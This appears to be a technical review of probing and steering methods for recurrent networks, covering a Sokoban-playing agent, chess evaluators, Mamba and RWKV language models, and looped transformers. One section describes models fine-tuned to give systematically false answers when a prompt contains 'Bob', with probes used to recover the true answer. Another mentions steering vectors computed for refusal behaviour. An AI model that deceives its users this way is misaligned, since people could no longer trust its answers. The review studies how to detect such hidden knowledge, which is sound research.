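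Stopping the erasure early doesn't solve the problem. In one test, the concept and the task label agreed in 80% of the artificial examples. At the point where the classifier's accuracy began to drop, changing the concept in the input shifted its predicted probability by about 25%, more than before the erasure.

None of these classifiers used a recurrent network. But the argument requires only a fixed vector and a linear probe, so it applies to hidden states too.

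### What a random direction can rule out

One control is to erase the same number of random directions and compare the damage. If the network does just as badly, the damage from erasing the probe's directions isn't evidence that the network uses the concept. If erasing the probe's directions does much more damage, that damage at least isn't due to losing dimensions in general.

This only partly answers the objection from correlated features. In a state with 512 units, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.04 with any feature the network relies on, so erasing it barely affects that feature. In the example above, the probe's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the entry that determines the output. Erasing the probe's direction would therefore do far more damage than erasing a random one, even though the network doesn't use the concept.

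A better remedy is to fit the probe on examples that all have the same task label, as Kumar and colleagues do when they need a probe that uses only the concept. In a game, we could fit it to steps at which the network chose the same move, so that the features that drive the choice of move are less useful to the probe. We can also try the whole procedure on a network that we know doesn't use the concept. If the procedure harms that network as well, then harm to another network is little evidence that it uses the concept.

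### Adding a direction

Researchers can also push the state towards a different value of the concept, which they call steering. With $w$ for the probe's weights and $\alpha$ for the strength of the push, the new state is

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

The probe's weighted sum rises by $\alpha\lVert w \rVert^2$. For the two-unit probe with $\alpha = 0.5$, it rises by 2.5, which raises the probability for the state (0.8, −0.3) from 0.80 to 0.98. The correction of subject number in the language model worked on the same principle, and the size of the change to the hidden state depended on the probe's error.

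Successful steering is better evidence than erasure because it produces the particular new behaviour that the concept predicts, not just worse performance. Damaging a network can make it fail in many ways but is unlikely to make it carry out a different plan competently. However, the added vector might change the network's behaviour for a trivial reason. If the probe's direction for "the player will go left" is close to the output layer's weights for the move "left", adding it makes the player go left at once, whether or not the network has a plan. Effects that appear many moves later are therefore more convincing evidence of a plan.

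If steering has no effect, the push may have been too weak, or the network may use the concept at another site. Later steps can also overwrite the change. The probe may also detect something the output doesn't depend on, as with some of the toxicity features in the 2026 circuit-tracing study. Increasing $\alpha$ helps only up to a point, because a very large push creates states that never occur in normal use.

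### Two concepts in the Sokoban player

Bush and colleagues asked whether a network trained to play Sokoban only by trial and error had learned to plan. The network was not given a model of the game or a procedure for searching through moves. They say a player plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does.

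The network has three layers with 32 channels each. The layers are ConvLSTMs, so each square's new values depend on the previous values at that square and its neighbours. The two concepts are the player's next move onto a square and the player's next push of a box off that square.

Averaging the paper's F1 scores over the five classes (the four directions and "never") gives these macro F1 scores for probes that read one square and probes that read a block of nine:

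| Probe input | Moves, one square | Moves, nine squares | Pushes, one square | Pushes, nine squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| First layer | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Second layer | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Third layer | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The single-square probes have only 160 weights, so they have little room to learn the concepts by themselves. But the single-square baseline is very weak, because each square of the raw board shows one of only seven things, such as a wall or a box on a target, so a probe that reads it can give at most seven different predictions. This baseline never predicted "up", "down" or "left" for either concept. The nine-square baseline is fairer, but it still scores more than 0.4 below the nine-square probes on the cell state.

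The researchers also tested whether the network plans by storing its next action, the one after that, and so on up to ten steps ahead. Linear probes given a layer's entire cell state did only slightly better than probes given the raw board. The network could still store the sequence in a form that a linear probe can't read, so Bush and colleagues go too far in counting the hypothesis as falsified. The result does show that the two square-by-square concepts are much easier to read than any such sequence.

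### Reading the plan

Applying a single-square probe to all 64 squares produces a map of arrows, with blanks where the probe predicts "never". The arrows usually join up into routes, and the routes for boxes usually end at targets. The probe reads each square separately, so it can't have joined the arrows into routes itself.

The network updates its state three times per move, so Bush and colleagues could watch the routes develop before the player moved. Some grew forwards from a box, others backwards from a target, and several could grow during the same update. Routes that wouldn't work also changed. In one level, the first route took a box down a corridor, which would have blocked the player's way to another box. A few updates later, the probe showed a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, two routes led to the same target until one of them switched to a different target.

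The routes still appeared when the researchers removed the player from the board, but they sometimes disappeared again after many steps. They also appeared in levels with five or six boxes, although all the training levels had four. Most of these examples come from levels that the researchers designed to make the routes easy to see, so they don't show how often each pattern occurs in ordinary play.

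In 1,000 episodes across many levels, the researchers made the player stand still for its first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra updates. The probes' macro F1 rose over these updates, which the researchers interpret as the plan getting better. Some of that rise is unsurprising, because the labels record what the player did after the wait, and states from the end of the wait are closer to that decision.

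Another experiment provides clearer evidence that the extra updates extend a search. The researchers built 80 levels with one box next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level impossible. Without waiting, the player could solve at least half of the levels with corridors of length 2. To solve at least half, it needed one waiting step at length 4, two at length 10 and three at length 14. In levels with the longest corridors, the decoded path grew backwards from the far end. Once it reached the entrance, the plan for the near box changed.

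### Changing the plan

To test whether the player uses these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. The player normally takes the short route. In one set of levels, the player has two ways to reach the boxes, and in the other, a box has two ways to reach a target. Each set has 200 levels, but they are rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

Bush and colleagues changed the cell state of one layer at a time. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added the vector for the right direction to the square where the long route begins, until the player or the box had passed it. An attempt counted as successful only if the player solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors from probes with random weights, rescaled to a similar length:

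| Layer | Player's route, trained | Player's route, random | Box's route, trained | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often. Some worked quite often and others hardly at all, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points across the five random probes. Presumably, almost any disturbance on the short route can sometimes make the player avoid it. Without this control, we might have credited the concept with the full 56.2% success rate for boxes in the first layer, but random vectors achieve more than half of that.

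Leaving out the "never" vectors made steering less successful, especially for the player's own route. Much of the effect on the player's route comes from marking the short route as one the player won't take. Steering box routes depended less on this marking, so the researchers suggest that the network plans the two kinds of route differently.

Comparing the probe's vector with random vectors of the same length shows that the direction of the push matters, but like random erasure, this comparison can't show that the probe's vector contains only the concept. Damage to some other feature is an unlikely explanation because the player still solved the level, by a route that it normally doesn't take. In the examples that the researchers examined, the probes also showed the plan changing to the long route.

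The researchers then tried to improve the player's performance on 200 levels with blocked-corridor traps like those described above. The player could not solve any of these levels without waiting. Adding a vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the first box out of the way, let it solve many of them immediately. This improvement is especially hard to explain as damage to the network, because the player had always failed these levels when it didn't wait.

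These levels also produced a null result. In the second layer, adding the vector for pushing the box out of the way worked no better than adding a random vector, although that layer has the highest probe score for pushes. The same kind of vector changed the box's route in 72.7% of attempts in the other set of levels, so the null result alone is not enough to conclude that the network doesn't use the concept there. The vector for the player's own step also worked very well in the second layer in the corridor levels. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its planned moves and pushes in the second layer or just after it, but they did not trace the calculation, so this remains a guess.

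### When the plans appeared in training

The researchers saved the network after every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps, and fitted new probes to each saved version. Most of the increase in macro F1 came early, although the scores after 50 million steps were still somewhat below those of the finished network.

For each version, they also counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it could solve only if it first waited for five steps. Versions that gained more from waiting had higher probe scores in all three layers, and their decoded plans tended to improve more during the wait. We would expect this if the network uses the two concepts to plan. But many abilities improve early in training, so the timing alone would be weak evidence. The interventions are more convincing because they change the plan while leaving the rest of the network as it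 was.

Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in other networks. These include recurrent networks with either one layer and nine updates per move or nine layers and one update per move, and a feedforward network that plays Sokoban. They say it is still unknown whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### From the plan to the weights

Steering shows that the plan affects the player's moves, but it doesn't show how the network produces the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly worked this out in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which studies a similar recurrent network that plays Sokoban. They found that the network stores future moves in particular channels of its hidden state, which they call path channels.

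They then examined the convolutional kernels that connect these channels. A kernel is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every square to calculate its new value from its current value and those of the squares around it. The kernels between path channels encode how each action changes a position. For example, if the channel for moving right is active on one square, a kernel can activate the same channel on the next square to the right, which extends the route by one step. The kernels extend routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Bush and colleagues saw the plans they decoded grow in the same two directions.

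The weights also show how the network can abandon a route. The network places negative values in the channels at obstacles, and the same kernels carry these values back along the route. This deletes the last few steps and allows another route to replace it, which is a form of backtracking. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the kernels as part of a learned transition model, meaning that the network has learned some of the rules for how actions change the board.

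A probe's direction might mix the plan with some other feature, but the kernels give a separate reason to call the channels a plan, because their weights perform the operations needed to extend a route. This analysis explains only part of one network, however, and it took far more work than fitting a probe.

### Does a higher score mean a more important concept?

A network can use some concepts more than others, and the probe scores from a concept sweep may not show which concepts matter most to it. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, tested whether they do on the network that the chess program Stockfish uses to evaluate positions. The network is small and feedforward rather than recurrent, but in chess researchers can measure a concept's importance by playing games.

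For each of six concepts, they trained a new version of the network without any positions in which the concept is true. The new version then played 9,000 games against the ordinary one. They measured the loss of strength in Elo points, the usual rating scale in chess, on which a deficit of 31.6 points means scoring about 45.5% instead of 50%:

| Positions left out of training | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
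| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns are on dark squares | 1.8 |

The researchers designed the last concept to be useless, and its effect was not significant. They fitted probes to the network's second layer, using a million positions. The probes were most accurate for the queen and least accurate for the pawn. But they were almost equally accurate for a pair of bishops and a pair of knights, although the bishops mattered about twice as much.

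The researchers compared three ways of using probe scores to predict importance. The errors in this table are the average error, in Elo points, when a linear model predicts the importance of one concept from the other five:

| Predictor | Correlation, linear probe | Correlation, neural probe | Error, linear probe | Error, neural probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the ordinary network | 0.69 | 0.73 | 9.6 | 8.8 |
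| Accuracy minus that on an untrained network | 0.64 | 0.72 | 10.5 | 8.9 |
| Accuracy minus that on the network trained without the concept | 0.83 | 0.92 | 5.7 | 3.7 |

Guessing the average of the other five concepts, without using the probes, gives an error of 10.2 points, so the linear probe's accuracy hardly improves the prediction. With only six concepts, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and the correlations in the first two rows are below that. Subtracting the score of an untrained network doesn't help, although it is still useful for measuring what training added.

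The third predictor does much better, but it requires training a new network for every concept, and researchers who have those networks can measure importance directly by having them play each other. The neural probe's advantage may partly reflect how tightly a small network has to compress its information. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and reconstruct the position from them. For two concepts about White's queen, the linear probe's accuracy on the 32 numbers fell during training, even though the reconstruction kept the information.

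Their measure of importance also differs from those used in ablation or steering. Leaving positions out of training shows how much the network gains from learning about them, but the network may also learn other things from those positions. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge this and checked how the restricted networks valued each piece. The network that had never seen a one-sided pair of knights overvalued the second knight. Yet for the less important concepts, including the knight pair, the probes were about as accurate on the restricted networks as on the ordinary one.

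## Do these methods work on state-space models and looped transformers?

Probing and steering work about as well on newer recurrent language models as on transformers, at least when researchers use the activations passed between layers. The recurrent state is far larger than these activations, and different ways of reading it have given very different results. What counts as a site also differs in these models. State-space models such as Mamba carry a state from one word to the next, as an LSTM does, but the state can be a matrix. Looped transformers run the same layers several times on each word, so a sweep over sites has to cover the loops as well as the layers.

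### The two sites in a Mamba layer

Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent language model, read text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each layer adds its output for the current token to the residual stream, as in a transformer. Each layer also keeps a recurrent state of fixed size, which summarises the tokens so far. Researchers can probe the residual stream, the state, or both. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, write the update of a layer's state as

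$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input, $s_t$ the state and $y_t$ the layer's output. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ sets where new content is added to the state, and $C_t$ sets which parts of the state contribute to the output. $D_t$ adds some of the input directly to the output. In Mamba, $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the current input but not on the previous state, unlike an LSTM's gates, which depend on both.

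Suppose one row of the state has two entries that start at 0 and don't decay. The first token writes 0.5 to the first entry and the second token writes −0.5 to the second, so the row becomes (0.5, −0.5). If $C_t$ is (1, 0), the layer reads 0.5 from the state. If $C_t$ is (1, 1), it reads 0, and a probe on the layer's output can't recover either value, although the state still contains both. A closed output gate similarly hides the contents of an LSTM's cell state.

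The two sites also differ greatly in size. In the 24-layer Mamba-130M, the residual stream has 768 numbers per token, while each layer's state is a matrix with 16 columns. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, report that this matrix has 2,048 rows, which makes 32,768 numbers. But Mamba's usual design has two rows for each number in the residual stream, which would give 1,536 rows and 24,576 numbers. Either way, a linear probe on one layer's state needs at least 32 times as many weights as a probe on the residual stream, so it can memorise far more.

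### When the model gives false answers

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested whether probes can find the right answer in a model that gives the wrong one. (The AAAI conference published the paper in 2025 as *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*) They used a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and BTLM, a 3-billion-parameter transformer trained on the same text. They fine-tuned a separate version of each model for each of 11 two-answer tasks. Each version learned to answer truthfully if the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic errors if it contained "Bob".

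The researchers then trained linear probes for the right answer on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". These are the average AUROCs over the 11 tasks:

| Probe | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |

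A contrast pair is a question written twice, once with each of its two possible answers. For this probe, the paper's summary table lists the transformer's score as 0.52, but its scores on the 11 tasks in the preprint's appendix average 0.71. The 0.52 looks like a copying error, because it is the transformer's score on the last task.

These results rule out one false positive discussed earlier, in which the probe merely reads the answer the model is about to give. Such a probe would do badly here because that answer is often false. The results are weaker evidence that Mamba is easier to probe than a transformer. About half of logistic regression's advantage on Mamba comes from multiplication, where it scored 0.83, compared with 0.48 on the transformer. Paulo and colleagues also combined the probe outputs from all layers into a detector that tells "Bob" questions from "Alice" questions. It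 worked slightly worse on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82, depending on the probe) than on the transformer (0.81 to 0.85).

On two arithmetic tasks, the probes stayed close to chance in both models. On one of these tasks, squaring numbers, Mamba's own answers to the hard "Alice" questions scored 0.77, while no probe scored above 0.52. The model evidently had some information about the right answer that the probes missed. The probes read only the residual stream, and the answer may have been easier to find in the recurrent state.

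### Steering through the state

Paulo and colleagues did use the state for steering. They calculated the average state for examples that show a behaviour, such as refusing a request, and subtracted the average for examples that don't:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{behaviour}] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{no behaviour}]$$

Adding a similar vector calculated for the residual stream changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. In the larger pair of models, RWKV and the transformer Llama 2, some behaviours also changed less in RWKV, but RWKV responded more consistently.

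Adding the state vector also steered Mamba and RWKV. (Mamba's layers have a second state for a convolution over recent tokens, and each layer's state in this version of RWKV is a set of matrices.) Steering through both the residual stream and the state generally had a slightly larger effect than steering through either alone, but a smaller effect than the sum of the two. The researchers suggest this is because changing the residual stream already changes the state. For one behaviour in Mamba, adding the state vector slightly weakened the effect.

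A change to the state can last because the model carries it forward. To change the style of a story, the researchers added a state vector once, just before the reply, whereas they would add a residual-stream vector at every token. Adding a vector for "use French" minus "write in English" made RWKV tell a story about dogs in French. But the paper shows only a few chosen stories, so we can't tell how reliably this works.

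### Why the state is hard to read

Wagh and Singh probed Mamba's state directly. They averaged its 16 columns into one and trained a small non-linear probe to classify sentences as grammatically acceptable or not. The probe classified all 1,043 test sentences as acceptable, including the 322 that weren't. A probe on the average of the layer outputs did better, with a correlation of 0.25 between its predictions and the labels. The states for unrelated sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, so Wagh and Singh concluded that the first probe's input was effectively constant.

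A high cosine similarity doesn't show that information is missing, though. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but a linear probe can separate them by the sign of the second entry. Subtracting the average state and rescaling each entry across the training set would make such differences easier to learn. Wagh and Singh's probe instead normalised each vector separately, which doesn't remove what the vectors have in common.

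Their results also contradict the claim that the input was constant. A probe on the same kind of averaged state could tell positive from negative sentences 79.0% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the averaged outputs. Averaging the columns may also have destroyed some information, just as averaging 0.5 and −0.5 gives 0. The failure on grammar therefore shows only that this way of reading the state didn't work, and the state may still contain the information.

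*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) shows how much the choice of coordinates can matter in Mamba models trained to recall which value went with which key. The entries of the state have no clear pattern, but projecting the state onto the vocabulary produces a table that closely matches the original keys and values.

### Reading hidden steps from the state

Wang and Reid read the state without training a probe on labels. Their method, a Jacobian lens, measures how small changes in the state affect the model's final activations and averages these effects over 1,000 texts. It then uses the averages to translate a state into the words that the state makes more likely. They tested the lens on prompts with a known intermediate concept. For example, the prompt "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border ..." never mentions its intermediate concept, Seattle.

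The score below runs from 0 to 1 and is higher if the concept ranks near the top of the vocabulary in at least one layer. These are the results for five of the six kinds of task on Mamba-2, with 2.7 billion parameters:

| Task | Residual stream | State | Both | Both, with shuffled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in several steps | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.515 |
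| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.350 |
| Word association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.117 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.092 |

The last column shows a control that puts the state's entries in a fixed random order before applying the lens. This keeps the state the same size but breaks the match between its entries and the lens. For most tasks, the score then falls to about the level of the residual stream, so the gain doesn't come just from having more numbers to read. For poetry, the state adds very little.

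In the Space Needle example, Seattle ranks first in one layer's state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, Seattle drops out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processes "its northern border", then returns at the end. Conversely, in a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, "May" appears in the residual stream but never reaches the top 100 in the state. Searching only the state or only the residual stream would have missed one of these concepts for at least part of the prompt.

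The lens also found more words when it read more layers. After a list of 80 words, it found an average of 6.7 earlier words among its top five predictions when it read the state in 63 layers, but only 3.1 when it read 23.

### Changing the concept in the state

To test whether the model uses a concept, Wang and Reid pushed the activations from one concept towards another. When they edited both the state and the residual stream of Mamba-2, the new concept appeared among the five most likely next words in 333 of 335 trials. This is weak evidence that the model uses the concept, because the lens is built from directions that make the model output particular words.

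In a harder test, the model must give an answer that depends on the concept. If the edit replaces Brazil with Mexico in a question about language, the answer should become Spanish. The models often gave the new concept itself, in this case Mexico. In Mamba-3, editing the state alone produced the right new answer in 16 of 90 trials, but editing the state and the residual stream together never did.

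An earlier version of the edit succeeded in 19 of 90 trials on Mamba-3, compared with 1 of 90 for random directions, so the state can influence such answers. On Mamba-2, it succeeded in only 1 of 90 trials, although the lens reads that model's state well. The unedited Mamba models answered only 20 to 27 of the 90 original questions correctly, which may partly explain the low success rates.

The study also includes a hybrid, Nemotron-3.5, which combines Mamba-2 layers with attention layers. The researchers inserted a word into the recurrent state and prompted the model to name it, which the model did in 93 of 99 trials. But the lens didn't read the attention layers' separate record of earlier tokens, so low scores on both the recurrent state and the residual stream can't show that a hybrid has lost a concept.

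### The loop as an axis of the sweep

A looped transformer applies a block of layers to its own output several times before it predicts the next token. The vector that it passes from loop to loop is its recurrent state. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, compare eight such models, including these three:

| Model | Layers in the loop | Layers outside it | Loops in training | Numbers per token at each site |
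|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B | 48 | 0 | 4 | 2,048 |
| Huginn | 4 | 4 | Varies, 32 on average | 5,280 |
| Parcae-1.3B | 8 | 16 | Varies, 8 on average | 1,536 |

Each pass through a layer is a separate place to probe, which researchers call a virtual layer. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, which gives 192 virtual layers, so testing 200 concepts at each one takes 38,400 probes, even at a single token position.

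Some of these sites are less informative than others. Ouro-1.4B was trained with four loops, and when Olszowiec and colleagues ran it for six, its accuracy in predicting the next word of a maths problem fell from 0.605 to 0.580. The model was never trained to use the states beyond the fourth loop. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that in three of four models, each layer's state approaches a fixed value as the loops continue. Probing more loops in those models then gives nearly the same score each time, and the repeated scores shouldn't count as independent evidence.

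The design also affects how to interpret a score from a late loop. Ouro receives the prompt only once, so the looped state has to carry that information from then on, while Huginn and Parcae receive the prompt again at every loop. If a concept is readable in Huginn's tenth loop, the model may have kept it since the second loop or recomputed it from the prompt.

### Looking for reasoning steps across loops

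Looped models might solve a problem step by step without writing the steps down. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such steps in Huginn, using 67 arithmetic problems that it answered correctly, such as 2 × 3 + 1. If Huginn worked in steps, the intermediate result (6) should become readable before the final answer (7). To read the state after each loop, they applied the model's output layer to it, either directly or after passing it through the model's last two layers.

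Both numbers rose quickly in the ranking during the first loops, and the final answer generally ranked higher, apart from a reversal around the sixth loop. The researchers concluded that there was little evidence of step-by-step reasoning. But their method only finds results in a form that the output layers can turn into a word. The output also depended on which of the two versions they used. From the same state after the block's fourth layer, the direct version gave words such as "friendships", while the other gave digits.

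Huginn's accuracy on school maths problems supports the same conclusion. Without written reasoning, it rose only from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32. It was at least 24.9% when the model wrote out its reasoning.

Looped transformers usually settle a prediction too early to reach it through many steps across loops. In six of the eight models that Olszowiec and colleagues tested, the first loop settled 76% to 89% of the words in the answers. Huginn took longer, settling 33% in the first loop and reaching 90% only after 8 to 11 of its 16 loops. Blayney and colleagues trained linear probes for the answers to multiple-choice questions, and their accuracy on Huginn also rose gradually, levelling off after about ten loops. A gradual rise can come from refining one answer, so it isn't evidence of separate steps.

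### Does a probe from one loop work in another?

Researchers can test each loop's probe on every other loop, as in a temporal generalisation matrix. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this for a version of Ouro-2.6B, using linear probes that pick the best of several finished answers. At the eighth layer, the probe was right 40% of the time in the first loop, 56% in the second and 63% in the third, compared with 28% for guessing. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 33% and 42%, which Kirin could not explain, so the first loop's score is barely evidence of anything.

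Probes trained in the first loop did 11 to 21 points worse in the fourth loop than probes trained there. But at two of the three layers tested, probes trained in the fourth loop worked about as well in the first loop as the first loop's own probes. Kirin's explanation is that the direction stays largely the same, but the signal is weak in the first loop, so a probe trained there estimates the direction poorly. Testing only the first-loop probes would have wrongly suggested that the encoding changes between loops.

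Kirin also predicted whether an answer would be right from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its words. On a second set of questions, facts about the question, such as the length of the proof, raised the baseline to 0.681. Adding the hidden states raised it only to 0.734, a gain that could be due to chance. Much of the original gap may therefore reflect how hard the questions were. Steering along probe directions did not improve the model's answers.

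In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) found that a concept can be readable in two successive loops even though a linear map can't carry it from one to the other. When Ouro was given a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", Italy was readable in both the second and third loops, but the lens lost it at the boundary between them. Ouro's training makes the state at the end of each loop easy to turn into words, and the next loop converts it into a different form. This is compatible with Kirin's result, because a layer can use the same code in every loop while the information takes another form in between.

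The boundary also affects interventions. In Ouro, the researchers had to repeat an edit in every remaining loop because each loop tended to rebuild the original concept. In Huginn, editing only the last stretch of loops that the lens could read worked as well as editing all of them. So when a single edit in an early loop has no effect, that is poor evidence that a looped model doesn't use the concept.

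The studies differ in what they read and how they tested it:

| Study | What it read | Main comparison or control | Was use tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Residual stream | A transformer trained on the same text | By steering, including through the state |
| Wagh and Singh | Averaged recurrent state, and layer outputs | A transformer, and repeated runs | No |
| Wang and Reid, on Mamba | Recurrent state, residual stream and both | Shuffled state, and random directions | Yes, with limited success |
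| Lu and colleagues | Looped state | The rank of an unrelated word | No |
| Blayney and colleagues | Looped state at every virtual layer | Held-out questions | No |
| Olszowiec and colleagues | Predictions after each loop | Eight models under the same tests | Only with random noise |
| Kirin | Looped state at selected layers | Shuffled labels, answer length and question difficulty | By steering, which failed |
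| Wang and Reid, on looped models | Looped state at every virtual layer | A standard transformer | Yes, by editing concepts |
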